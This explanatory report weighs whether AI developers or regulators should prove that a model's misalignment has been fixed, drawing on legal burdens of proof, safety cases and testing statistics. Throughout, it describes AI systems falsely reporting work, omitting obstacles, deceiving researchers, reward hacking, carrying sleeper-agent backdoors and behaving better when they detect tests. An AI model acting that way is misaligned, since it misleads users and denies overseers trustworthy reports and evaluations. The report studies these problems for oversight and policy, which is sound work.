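# Who should bear the burden of proof that an AI misalignment is fixed

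## What does it mean to bear the burden of proof that a misalignment is fixed?

The burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle a question. Courts depend on such rules, and regulators of drugs, aircraft and chemicals have their own versions. The issue arises for AI when a developer learns that one of its models acts against the developer's intentions, changes the model, and announces that the problem is fixed. Someone then has to decide whether to believe the announcement, which is harder for an AI model than for most products. Developers make these models by training, which adjusts billions of numerical parameters, and usually repair them with more training, so neither the fault nor the fix is a line of code that someone can inspect.

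Suppose a company sells a coding assistant, and customers discover that it has been reporting software tests as passed when it never ran them. The company withdraws the assistant, retrains it on examples of accurate reporting, and gives it 1,000 new tasks in which a false report would be easy to spot. The company finds no false reports and wants to resume sales. An official who oversees AI products sees the same results but still has doubts, because the tasks closely resemble the retraining examples and the assistant may behave differently on a long job for a real customer. Neither side has a further test that would settle the question.

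The case is invented, but it closely resembles recent events. In late September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, partly because of how the model reported its work to users, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays press reports that the model also tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The safety report published with it, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), has a section headed "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market. That comparison doesn't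 show whether GPT-6.2 improved on the withheld model, but it makes it hard to say that the reporting problem is fixed.

### Misalignment, fix and safeguard

A misalignment is a model's tendency to pursue aims or take actions that its developer or users did not intend. For example, a coding assistant that misreports whenever a test is tedious to run has a misalignment, though a single false report could be a fluke.

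A fix is a change to the model or its training that the developer says has removed a known misalignment. Whether the change worked is the question in dispute. A safeguard is a protection around the model, such as a classifier or monitor, that blocks or detects bad behaviour without changing the model's tendencies. The company could add a program that compares every report with the log of commands and stops any report that doesn't match. Customers would be better off, but the assistant would still misreport wherever the program didn't check. OpenAI used a safeguard when, according to Bloomberg, it resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

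Removing a fault and safeguarding against it are easy to confuse in practice, because either would reduce customer complaints. A regulator may reasonably decide that a good safeguard is enough, but the developer then has to prove that the safeguard works rather than that the fault is gone.

### Four questions under one name

In *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), the U.S. Supreme Court quoted a treatise that ranks "burden of proof" among the "slipperiest" of legal terms, and explained that the phrase has historically covered two separate duties. Assigning the burden of proof that a misalignment is fixed therefore means deciding who has each duty, how strong the evidence must be, and what happens to the model while the question is open.

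The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the question to be considered at all. A party that has this duty and offers no evidence loses, so if neither side offers any, the outcome depends on which side had the duty, as *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* points out. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker to the required degree, and it need not fall on the same party. An evidence textbook's summary, *§ 4.05 Key Points*, gives the example of self-defence. In some jurisdictions the accused must first produce some evidence of it, and then the prosecution must disprove it. A rule for AI could divide the two burdens in the same way. The company might have to hand over its test records, after which the official must show that the fault remains. Or the official might have to point to a concrete sign of trouble, such as a new complaint,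 after which the company must show that the fix worked.

*Schaffer* is close to a controlled experiment on the burden of persuasion, because the same judge decided the case twice with the burden on a different side each time. Brian Schaffer's parents thought that a Maryland school district had offered their son, who had learning disabilities, an inadequate education plan, and they wanted the district to pay for his private school. The administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. After a federal court held that the burden belonged to the district, the judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence evenly balanced, and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court later put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief. Some agencies have written rules that decide who wins when the evidence is balanced. Justice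 O'Connor, in an earlier opinion for the Court, described the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, under which a worker claiming benefits won in that situation.

The Supreme Court observed in *Schaffer* that evidence is very rarely this evenly balanced. That is true if the standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence must be, is "more likely than not", but it stops being true when the standard rises. Suppose that whoever bears the burden must make the judge 90% sure. The coding assistant then fares as follows.

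| Judge's confidence that the fault is gone | Developer must prove the fix | Regulator must prove the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Returns to sale | Returns to sale |
| 83% | Stays off sale | Returns to sale |
| 50% | Stays off sale | Returns to sale |
| 5% | Stays off sale | Stays off sale |

Who bears the burden affects the result only in the middle rows, because in the first and last rows the evidence is strong enough to settle the question under either allocation. With a standard of 90%, the two allocations give opposite results whenever the judge's confidence lies between 10% and 90%. With a standard of 75%, the disputed range runs from 25% to 75%, and at "more likely than not" it shrinks to an exact tie. The allocation therefore matters little if the standard is low and a great deal if it is high, so people who argue about the allocation without mentioning the standard may not be disagreeing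 about much.

The last of the four is the default: whether the model stays in use or out of use while the question is undecided. American special-education law has an explicit default, the "stay-put" provision that came up in *Schaffer*, which keeps a child in the current placement until the hearing is over. It is tempting to carry this over to AI, and it goes wrong quickly. The company in the example withdrew its assistant, so "stay put" would keep the assistant off the market. Had the company retrained the assistant while leaving it on sale, "stay put" would keep it on sale. The ordinary courtroom presumption, that whoever wants to change the present state of affairs should bear the burden, has the same defect. It puts the company that pulled its faulty model promptly in a worse position than a company that didn't bother. A rule for AI models would therefore have to state the default outright.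 (The precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify restrictions before anyone has proven the harm, is partly a view about this default.)

### Why a known fault is different from a first release

Before a model's first release, the people asking for proof have an open-ended list of possible faults and no particular reason to think the model has any one of them. After a known fault, the question is much narrower, namely whether a particular change removed that tendency. But the presumption that the model is sound is now weaker, because it has already shown the fault.

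Suppose, for illustration, that one new model in twenty has the misreporting fault, and that the company's tests catch it in four out of five models that have it and never raise a false alarm. A new model that passes still has about a 1% chance of having the fault. The coding assistant certainly had it, so suppose that this kind of retraining works half the time. If the retrained assistant passes the same tests, the chance that it still has the fault is one in six, which leaves the 83% chance in the table that the fault is gone. The same clean result would therefore meet a 90% standard for the new model but not for the retrained one. With other figures, a clean result would still leave more doubt about the retrained model, as long as faults survive retraining more often than they occur in new models.

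A known fault raises the amount of evidence needed, but it can also make good evidence easier to design, because the developer now knows what to look for. If the company can build a test that exposes the misreporting in 49 out of 50 models that have it, a clean pass brings the remaining chance of misreporting down to about 2%. Such tests may not be reliable, though, because some models show evaluation awareness, meaning they can tell when they are being tested, and may behave better when they notice.

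It also matters whether anyone understands the fault. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) cites the physicist Richard Feynman's reflections on the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Earlier flights had returned safely despite unexpected erosion, but Feynman argued that this didn't guarantee the next flight would be safe unless engineers completely understood the erosion. The coding assistant's case is similar if its false reports have stopped but nobody can explain why it made them.

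American courts face a version of this problem when defendants stop the conduct they are being sued over and then ask the judge to drop the case. Yonas Fikre sued the government for putting him on the No Fly List. The government took him off the list in 2016 and later supplied an official's declaration that he would not go back on it "based on the currently available information". In *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the case could continue, because the government had not met the "formidable burden" such defendants bear of showing that the conduct cannot reasonably be expected to recur. The declaration covered what Fikre had already done, but gave no assurance about what would happen if he did something similar in future. The several years that had passed without a relisting were not enough either.

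The parallel is imperfect. The Court wanted to stop defendants from suspending their conduct just long enough to escape judgment, whereas a coding assistant's relapse would not normally be a tactic of its maker. The case also concerned whether a lawsuit could continue, not who should win it. But the reasoning about evidence carries over fairly well. Results from situations already tested correspond to "currently available information", and the official in the example is asking about similar situations that have not come up yet.

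### Who bears the burden, and who judges

Most of the debate is about whether the developer or the regulator should bear the burden of proof. Wasil and colleagues, for example, want the developer to bear it. Under many such proposals, the developer would submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent auditor could also bear part of the burden, if the model could return to use only after the auditor vouched for the fix. So could an injured party. A customer who lost money because of a false report might have to prove in court that the fault had survived the retraining, even though the company knows far more about the model than the customer does.

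The judge might be an agency, a court or an expert panel. A draft bill from Anthropic illustrates how different parties could produce the evidence, argue the case and decide it, although the bill deals with dangerous models in general and not with claimed repairs. Developers would have to test their models and share the findings, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, an independent evaluator who saw a sufficiently grave danger would report it within 72 hours, and the Commerce Department would take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. The developer and the evaluator would thus produce the evidence, and the department would have to persuade the judge.

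In another arrangement, the developer is also the judge. OpenAI decided in September that GPT-6.1 Astra was not good enough to release, and in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was. The September decision shows that a company can rule against its own product. But a burden of proof is a rule about who loses, and a company that both makes the case and rules on it can lose only when it chooses to, so it bears the burden in name only. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the company's own tests for deception about coding work alongside external evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research. Outside testers add valuable evidence, but the developer remains the judge unless the testers or someone who reads their results can stop a release.

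### Premature closure

All these arrangements are supposed to prevent premature closure, which means declaring a misalignment resolved before the evidence warrants it. The coding assistant may really be fixed, but announcing that is still premature if the 1,000 tasks could not have shown whether it was.

Premature closure is a term from research on diagnostic error in medicine, where it means settling on a diagnosis too early. *Diagnostic errors by medical students* refers to work by Graber and colleagues that looked for causes of experienced doctors' mistakes, including premature closure. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students written cases, some of which contained a striking but misleading detail. One patient had abdominal pain, an irregular liver and a history of prostate cancer. He had cirrhosis,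 but his history made it tempting to conclude that the cancer had come back. When the misleading detail came at the start of a case, average accuracy fell from 0.27 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the students spent less time per word on the case. When it came at the end, accuracy fell to 0.17, but reading time did not differ significantly from the cases without it.

The students were told to work fast and trust their first impressions, which may have exaggerated the effect. Quicker reading could also mean that they were only looking for confirmation. Applying any of this to AI developers is an analogy, but it seems a fair one. Clean results soon after retraining are an early finding that fits what the developer hoped for, and the developer faces commercial pressure to move on.

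Al Essa and colleagues also report from their earlier work that doctors who knew which findings distinguish similar-looking diseases did not show these biases. For the coding assistant, a model that reports accurately can look the same as one that does so only when it detects monitoring. Both could pass all 1,000 tasks, so the company would need some other finding to tell them apart.

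## Who wants developers to prove the fix, and who wants regulators to prove the fault?

Hardly anyone in this debate writes about repairs. The people who want developers to bear the burden of proof are mostly AI safety researchers, and they usually have in mind a powerful new model that hasn't been released. Their opponents include libertarian policy writers, two computer scientists who regard AI as a normal technology, and the heads of some large technology companies, most of whom are also thinking about new products. Working out what any of them would say about a claimed fix therefore involves some guesswork, but it is useful because a known fault strengthens some of their arguments and badly weakens others.

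### The developer's burden

Wasil and colleagues propose "affirmative safety", under which a regulator sets limits on various risks and the developer has to show that it is keeping below them. They think it is backwards to treat a model as safe because testers looked for dangerous behaviour and found none, as some testers do. They suggest, for example, a limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. They compare this to nuclear power, where a reactor's designers have to show that they expect core damage less than once in 10,000 years. Other supporters prefer the comparison with drugs, which a manufacturer has to test before selling.

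Beneath the comparisons is a moral argument. A company that releases a model exposes other people to a risk that they didn't choose, and it does so for its own profit. It therefore owes them a justification, whereas they don't owe the company a proof that they are in danger. (A separate argument, that the developer knows the model best, would hold even if the developer had created no risk at all.)

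The moral argument also applies fairly well to repaired models, because a company that puts its retrained coding assistant back on sale is again exposing customers to something that has already gone wrong.

The moral argument is harder to apply to a repair, which usually reduces a risk, than to a new product, which adds one. Suppose the company had left the faulty assistant on sale while it worked on the retrained version. If only the retrained version needed a justification, the faulty one would stay on sale while the company collected its evidence, which is absurd. The company has to justify selling the assistant at all, in whichever version. The new version only has to be better than the old one to replace it, but it has to be good enough to stay on sale. The moral argument establishes who has to provide the justification, but not how good the assistant must be or what standard of proof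 applies.

### Would a demand for proof amount to a ban?

A common objection is that nobody knows how to prove a model safe, so a law that demanded proof would in effect ban AI development. Some proposals can be read this way. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI* quotes a Hawaii bill that would require anyone who wants to undertake an innovation "to show that it does not cause harm". If that requirement is taken literally, nobody could meet it for a kitchen knife, let alone a language model. Critics also worry that officials who couldn't get real proof might instead ask for an enormous document that only a company with a compliance department could produce, or for proof of some narrow point that has little to do with safety.

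The usual reply is that developers should have to provide evidence, not proof, and the more careful proposals do say this. The limits suggested by Wasil and colleagues allow for some remaining risk, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that developers can rarely demonstrate safety claims with certainty. The reply is fair, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If nobody can measure a risk as small as 1 in 100,000, a developer will find a limit that low about as hard to meet as certainty.

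The objection is much weaker when the fault is known. Showing that the coding assistant no longer misreports its tests is a far smaller task than showing that it is safe, and a company that fails temporarily loses one product rather than the right to develop AI. But the worry about narrow proof is greater, because the company might truthfully show that the assistant has stopped misreporting software tests even though it has started misreporting whether it made a backup.

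### Safety cases

Most researchers who want developers to prove the fix favour presenting the evidence as a safety case. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objectives, which define "safe enough"; the scope, which sets the conditions under which the claim holds; the evidence, which consists of test results and other observable facts; and the arguments, which explain why that evidence shows that the system meets the objectives.

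For the coding assistant, the objective might be that it files no more false reports than a competent human programmer. (Developers of self-driving cars often make a similar comparison with human drivers.) The scope might cover jobs of up to two hours. The evidence would include the 1,000 clean tasks, and the argument would have to explain why clean results on those tasks imply honest reports on two-hour jobs for real customers. The official in the example doubts that inference, and a company that only announces the clean results has not argued for it.

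A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because it assumes the system is unsafe unless the developer argues convincingly that it is safe. It can also return the burden to the developer later. Buhl and colleagues want developers to specify in advance which changes to a model would require an updated case, and to update the case when something goes wrong, such as when users find a new way around the model's restrictions. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, are stricter and want auditors to keep investigating after release and regulators to revoke a model's certification immediately if new evidence invalidates its safety case. Discovering a serious misalignment would presumably invalidate it, and the developer would then have to start again.

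Clymer and colleagues also sort the possible arguments into four kinds, which they explain with a robber and a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), if he is in jail (control), if he doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if the head of a security service vouches for its safety (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the word of another AI system that people have good reason to trust.

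Once a model has shown misaligned behavior, its developer can't plausibly argue that it is incapable of that behavior. The developer can instead make a control argument, which relies on a safeguard, or a trustworthiness argument, which claims that the misalignment is fixed. Clymer and colleagues think that justifying the trustworthiness of advanced systems will probably require fundamental advances in research, so a developer that announces a fix may have chosen a harder argument than it needed. The maker of the coding assistant, for example, could admit that the tendency might still be there and concentrate on showing that its log-checking program catches false reports.

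Developers write their own safety cases, and an evaluator may not notice what they have left out. Clymer and colleagues therefore want independent experts to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the evaluator can consider both sides before deciding. The developer would still bear the burden of persuasion.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise all this from the standpoint of safety engineering, the field that invented safety cases. They note that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. Their main complaint is that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" and much of the notation, but mostly argue that a finished model is safe because the developer looked for problems and didn't find any.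 Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development to reduce the chance of harm, and test flights are only part of the argument.

This criticism applies especially to repairs. Citing the 1,000 clean tasks is the kind of argument that Feakins and colleagues consider insufficient. They would presumably ask how the assistant came to misreport (perhaps its training rewarded reports that looked complete) and what the company changed at that stage. Without an answer, the safety case risks becoming what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that exists to approve a decision somebody has already made.

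Safety engineers would also be wary of the word "fixed", because they try to eliminate a hazard and, where they can't, they reduce it and record what is left. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of unintended aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The remainder is a residual risk that somebody has to accept. In British practice this person or body, the "risk owner", may stop reducing the risk when the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If developers reported repairs this way, a regulator could ask who had accepted the remaining risk and why, instead of arguing about whether under 1% counts as fixed.

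It is uncertain how well any of this would work. Buhl and colleagues admit there is little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety, even in industries that have used them for decades, although most practitioners believe they do.

### The regulator's burden

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American think tank, is probably the best-known advocate of the opposite default. He calls it "permissionless innovation", meaning that people should be able to try new technologies without asking anyone first. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that the law should generally treat an innovation as innocent until proven guilty. Critics who believe an AI product is dangerous "need to prove it", using an analysis that counts the product's benefits as well as its risks. He worries about the harm caused by delay, but his central argument is that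 people discover what is wrong with a technology by using it, so a rule that prevents the trial also prevents anyone from learning from the error.

It isn't obvious what this implies for a repair. To learn from an error, somebody has to check that the correction worked, which favours asking for evidence. But developers improve their models constantly, and a developer that had to prove every correction would make fewer of them. It might also search less hard for faults if finding one meant taking on a burden that less curious competitors avoided.

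The comparison with criminal law doesn't settle the matter either. Someone convicted of one burglary is still presumed innocent if accused of another. Whether a retrained model deserves a fresh presumption depends on whether it is still the same model in the relevant respect, which is the point in dispute.

Thierer approves of lawsuits, consumer protection law and agencies' power to recall products, and he accepts strict precaution against some potential harms, such as irreversible or catastrophic ones. A recall power seems well suited to a known fault. Under his approach, the maker of the coding assistant could resume sales immediately, and the official could recall the product if the false reports continued.

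The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar position by a different argument. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, considers a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and breaks traffic laws or steals to do so. They expect its owners to shut it down and redesign it at once. More generally, they expect organisations to withhold important decisions from an AI system until it has performed reliably on less important ones. On this view, the developer bears a burden of proof, but its customers enforce it.

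That works if customers can see the fault. A robot that robs a stationery shop will attract attention, but the coding assistant's false reports are much harder to notice, because customers pay for the assistant partly to avoid running the tests themselves.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they object to stronger government measures in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*. They concede that restrictions on the companies that create a risk are "morally satisfying". But they think an intervention needs stronger justification if it responds to anticipated harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal democratic procedures.

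Their main concern in that essay is misuse, such as criminals using AI for cyberattacks. By their criteria, a law requiring evidence of a repair would need much less justification. The original harm has already happened, although its recurrence is hypothetical. And when a company's own product misleads an honest customer, there is no criminal between the company and the victim. If a legislature passed the law in the ordinary way, their third concern would also disappear.

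In September 2026, two industry leaders argued that companies already have enough reason to be careful. According to Zee News' *Pace yourself vs Stop Frankenstein*, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called safety "an engineering problem" and said that a company that isn't confident in a product's safety shouldn't release it. He saw no need for new regulation because the market already rewards such caution. *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point about incentives when he distanced himself from those calls. He said that AI companies would face "significant" liability if their models caused harm, and that Meta had delayed its own Muse agent to strengthen its security without waiting for others to do the same. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed the slowdown three days earlier,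 and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had endorsed it.

Huang and Zuckerberg expect the developer to satisfy only itself that its model is safe, so for a claimed fix the burden of proof would exist in name only. Zuckerberg's answer is that a company that decides wrongly will pay for it in court. It may, but a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the injured customer usually has to prove the case. Weeks before Zuckerberg's statement, for example, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion, according to Thomas, to settle lawsuits by American states alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

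### Liberty, capture and market entry

Three arguments recur on this side, and a known fault affects each of them differently.

The argument from liberty is that the state shouldn't restrict people without a justification they could reasonably be expected to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a core principle of liberal democracy, and they think restrictions based on disputed theories about dangerous AI violate it. As a warning, they cite the American government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. But encryption software did what its makers intended, and the government feared the people who might use it. When a developer has announced that its own model misbehaves, the fault's existence is hardly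 controversial. Reasonable people can still disagree about whether the repair worked, which is a good reason to keep any restriction narrow, perhaps by limiting it to the uses in which the fault appeared.

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, said in September 2026 that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for regulation while seeking exemptions from competition law. The fear is that large developers will help write rules that only they can meet.

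Regulatory capture is a danger, but it isn't clearly a reason to put the burden on the regulator. A captured agency can please the industry by doing nothing if it has to prove the fault, but to approve a fix it must at least issue a decision, which outsiders can criticise if they can see the evidence. Often they can't, since developers may keep parts of a safety case confidential. Buhl and colleagues also point out that reviewing safety cases requires subjective judgement, which makes favouritism possible, and that reviewers may come to depend on the industry for their knowledge of the subject.

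The argument about market entry is harder to answer. Thierer says that preventive rules raise compliance costs and keep new competitors out. Buhl and colleagues reply that only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models and that these companies can afford the cost. That is true of those companies, but many smaller ones build products by adapting someone else's model. A company that inherits a misalignment this way may have no record of the original training and so be unable to explain the fault. Shifting the burden to the original developer would make it answer for modifications it has never seen.

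Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, pose an even harder problem. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have, so a rule that keeps a faulty model out of use until somebody proves the fix would be nearly unenforceable. Governments might then be tempted to ban open release. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against that kind of escalation, partly because a defence that depends on a few companies controlling the technology fails all at once when somebody else learns to build it. Their argument is no weaker when a model has a known fault, which is, if anything, when the difference between open and closed models matters most.

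### What each side would accept for a known fault

The table applies these positions to the coding assistant's misreporting and to a powerful model's tendency to evade its developer's monitoring. The entries are inferences from what each author or executive has written or said about AI products in general.

| | Assistant that misreports tests | Powerful model that evades monitoring |
|---|---|---|
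| Wasil and colleagues | Probably outside their scheme, which covers only high-risk systems | Stays out of use until the developer shows that the risk is below the regulator's limit |
| Feakins and colleagues | Returns when the developer has traced and reduced the fault and someone has accepted the remaining risk | The same, but with much less tolerance for remaining risk |
| Thierer | Returns immediately, subject to recall and lawsuits | Stays out of use if critics can show a real danger of catastrophe |
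| Narayanan and Kapoor | Returns, and customers try it on unimportant jobs first | Developer treats the evasion as an engineering problem, and customers keep the model away from important decisions |
| Huang and Zuckerberg | Returns when the developer is confident | Returns when the developer is confident |

For the model that evades monitoring, Wasil and colleagues want evidence about how the developer trained it and what happens inside it, in addition to clean test results. One test they suggest is to give the developer a set of models that behave identically, some of which follow instructions only when they detect monitoring, and see whether the developer's tools can identify those. They conceded in 2024 that research on the insides of models had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. A developer held to their standard at that time would have had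 to keep the model out of use or argue that its safeguards were sufficient.

The table also shows that the two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Researchers who want developers to bear the burden mostly want it for catastrophic risks, which for Clymer and colleagues means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Thierer, who wants critics to bear it, makes an exception for catastrophic risks. Much of the remaining disagreement is about which faults belong in that category and who decides. Feakins and colleagues reasonably ask whether a model's pursuit of the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. A model's tendency to misreport tedious tests is a nuisance when it is testing a restaurant's booking page, but would be far more serious if the developer were also using the model to run safety tests on its successor.

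## Can either side prove its claim?

It makes little sense to give someone a burden of proof they could never meet. At first sight, the regulator's task seems much easier than the company's. The regulator needs only one reproducible false report to show that the coding assistant still misreports tests. The company would have to check every job the assistant might ever do to show that it never misreports them, and no number of clean tests can cover every possible job.

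The asymmetry is real, but it depends on the word "never". Suppose instead that the assistant used to misreport 1% of its jobs, and the company claims only to have halved the rate. The official runs 520 jobs and catches one false report. The old rate would have produced about five, so finding only one supports the company's claim. One failure in 520 is about seven times as likely at the halved rate as at the old one, according to a formula in Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If the old rate had been 0.1%, a single failure would count slightly against the company's claim, and a clean result would barely support it.

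One failure therefore always refutes "never", but it may not refute a claim about a rate.

### How much a clean result rules out

Suppose the retrained assistant completes n independent jobs without a false report. If its true rate of false reports is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the company can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. This means that an assistant with a rate above 3/n would produce a run this clean less than one time in twenty, not that the fix is 95% likely to have worked. Doctors use the same rule, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read about operations with no complications so far.

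| Clean runs | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | Probably none |

The company's 1,000 clean tasks put it in the first row. The third row is the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for AI systems escaping human control. The last row comes from *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), which deals with conventional programs. It avoids the three billion runs by proving through logical analysis that most of the program can't fail, and testing only the rest. Nobody knows how to do such an analysis for the billions of parameters in a large language model.

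Even these figures can be too generous. Kaur points out that test prompts often come in families, so a model that passes one prompt will probably pass others in the same family. If the company wrote 40 tasks and made 25 variants of each, and results within a family had a correlation of only 0.1, its 1,000 tasks would provide roughly as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The highest rate still possible would rise from 0.3% to about 1%.

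The company may also have tried several repairs. Suppose it retrained the assistant in 20 different ways, and every version still misreports 0.1% of jobs. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tasks by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. An official who sees only the version that passed wouldn't know about the failures, and should ask how many other versions the company tested.

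Showing that the assistant has no *other* faults takes far more testing. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised a way to bound the chance that the next job will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding assistants, after sorting the failures into 538 kinds with another AI model's help. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that this chance was below 10%. To establish the same bound for one named fault, they would need only about 30 runs in which it didn't appear.

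### When the tests don't resemble real use

These bounds apply only to jobs like the ones in the test. If the assistant misreports only on jobs longer than two hours, and the company tested only shorter ones, the assistant could pass a million tests and still misreport on every long job. Kaur shows that without some assumption linking the tests to real use, a clean result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

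The link between tests and real use is often weak. Kaur compared two popular collections of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur didn't check this. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a mismatch, but only if the developer knows exactly how the tests differ from real use.

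An obvious remedy is to test the model on real work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI took conversations that users had held with an earlier model, removed the later replies, and had the new model write the next one. They counted how often the new model misbehaved and used this to predict how often it would misbehave after release. Most of their forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate.

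One forecast, for GPT-5.4, was much less accurate. It concerned "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) that OpenAI already knew about from GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a larger sample would not have helped much. The study was about forecasting, not a claimed repair, but it shows that even a realistic test can badly underestimate a fault the developer knows to look for.

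### A test that a faulty model would pass

An official who has to decide wants to know how likely it is that the fault remains. The 3/n bound doesn't give that probability, which also depends on how likely the fault was to survive the repair and how often a model that still has the fault would pass the test.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 30% chance that the misreporting survived the retraining. Out of 1,000 repairs like this one, 300 would leave the fault in place and 700 would remove it. If a faulty model passes the test only 5% of the time, 15 of the 300 faulty models pass, along with all 700 sound ones. The chance that a model that passed is faulty is then 15 in 715, or about 2%. But if a faulty model passes 90% of the time, 270 of them pass, and the chance is 270 in 970, or about 28%. The company would report the same clean pass in both cases, but in the second the official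 learns almost nothing from it.

The company can estimate how often a faulty model passes by giving the test to a model it knows is faulty. Kaur considers this essential and notes that developers almost never publish the result. It should be easy after a repair, because the company still has the version of the assistant from before the retraining. If the old version misreports 200 of the 1,000 tasks, the tasks clearly expose the fault. If it misreports two, an unchanged assistant would still have a 14% chance of a clean result.

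This check fails if the retraining taught the assistant to recognise tests. The old version would misreport, while the new one would report accurately only when it detected signs of a test. Running more tests wouldn't help, because a model that recognises the test will pass 10,000 tasks as easily as 1,000.

The worry that training can hide a fault isn't new. In the 2024 paper "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into models, and it persisted through safety training. Since then, ordinary commercial models have begun to detect tests without anyone having trained them to.

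Models don't always mention that they think they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK's AI Security Institute of two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When testers asked afterwards whether an interaction had been a test, the rate at which the models identified tests rose from 12.5% to 45.5%, while the rate at which they raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Anyone who relied on the models' unprompted remarks would have concluded that evaluation awareness was falling. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's own developer, concedes that a model's silence about a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of the test.

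Asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test isn't reliable either, because the question itself may prompt a suspicion it didn't have at the time. Donnelly and colleagues therefore tried to detect awareness from a model's internal activity. They trained an open model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention the test in its reasoning. The sign showed them which tests the model had recognised. They then tried three families of tools for reading the model's internal activity, and none could reliably predict when the sign would appear. They describe this as an easy case in several respects, since the model relied on conspicuous clues.

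It is less clear how much awareness changes what models do. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. But in another episode, a model noticed that the situation was simulated, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it, though perhaps it should have refused. *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how far models' own values bias their answers, found that the bias shrank greatly when researchers told the models they were being tested. By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which awareness had little effect on the answers of open-weight models.

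With evidence this mixed, an official can't assume that a faulty model would pass 90% of the time, and the company can't assume 5%.

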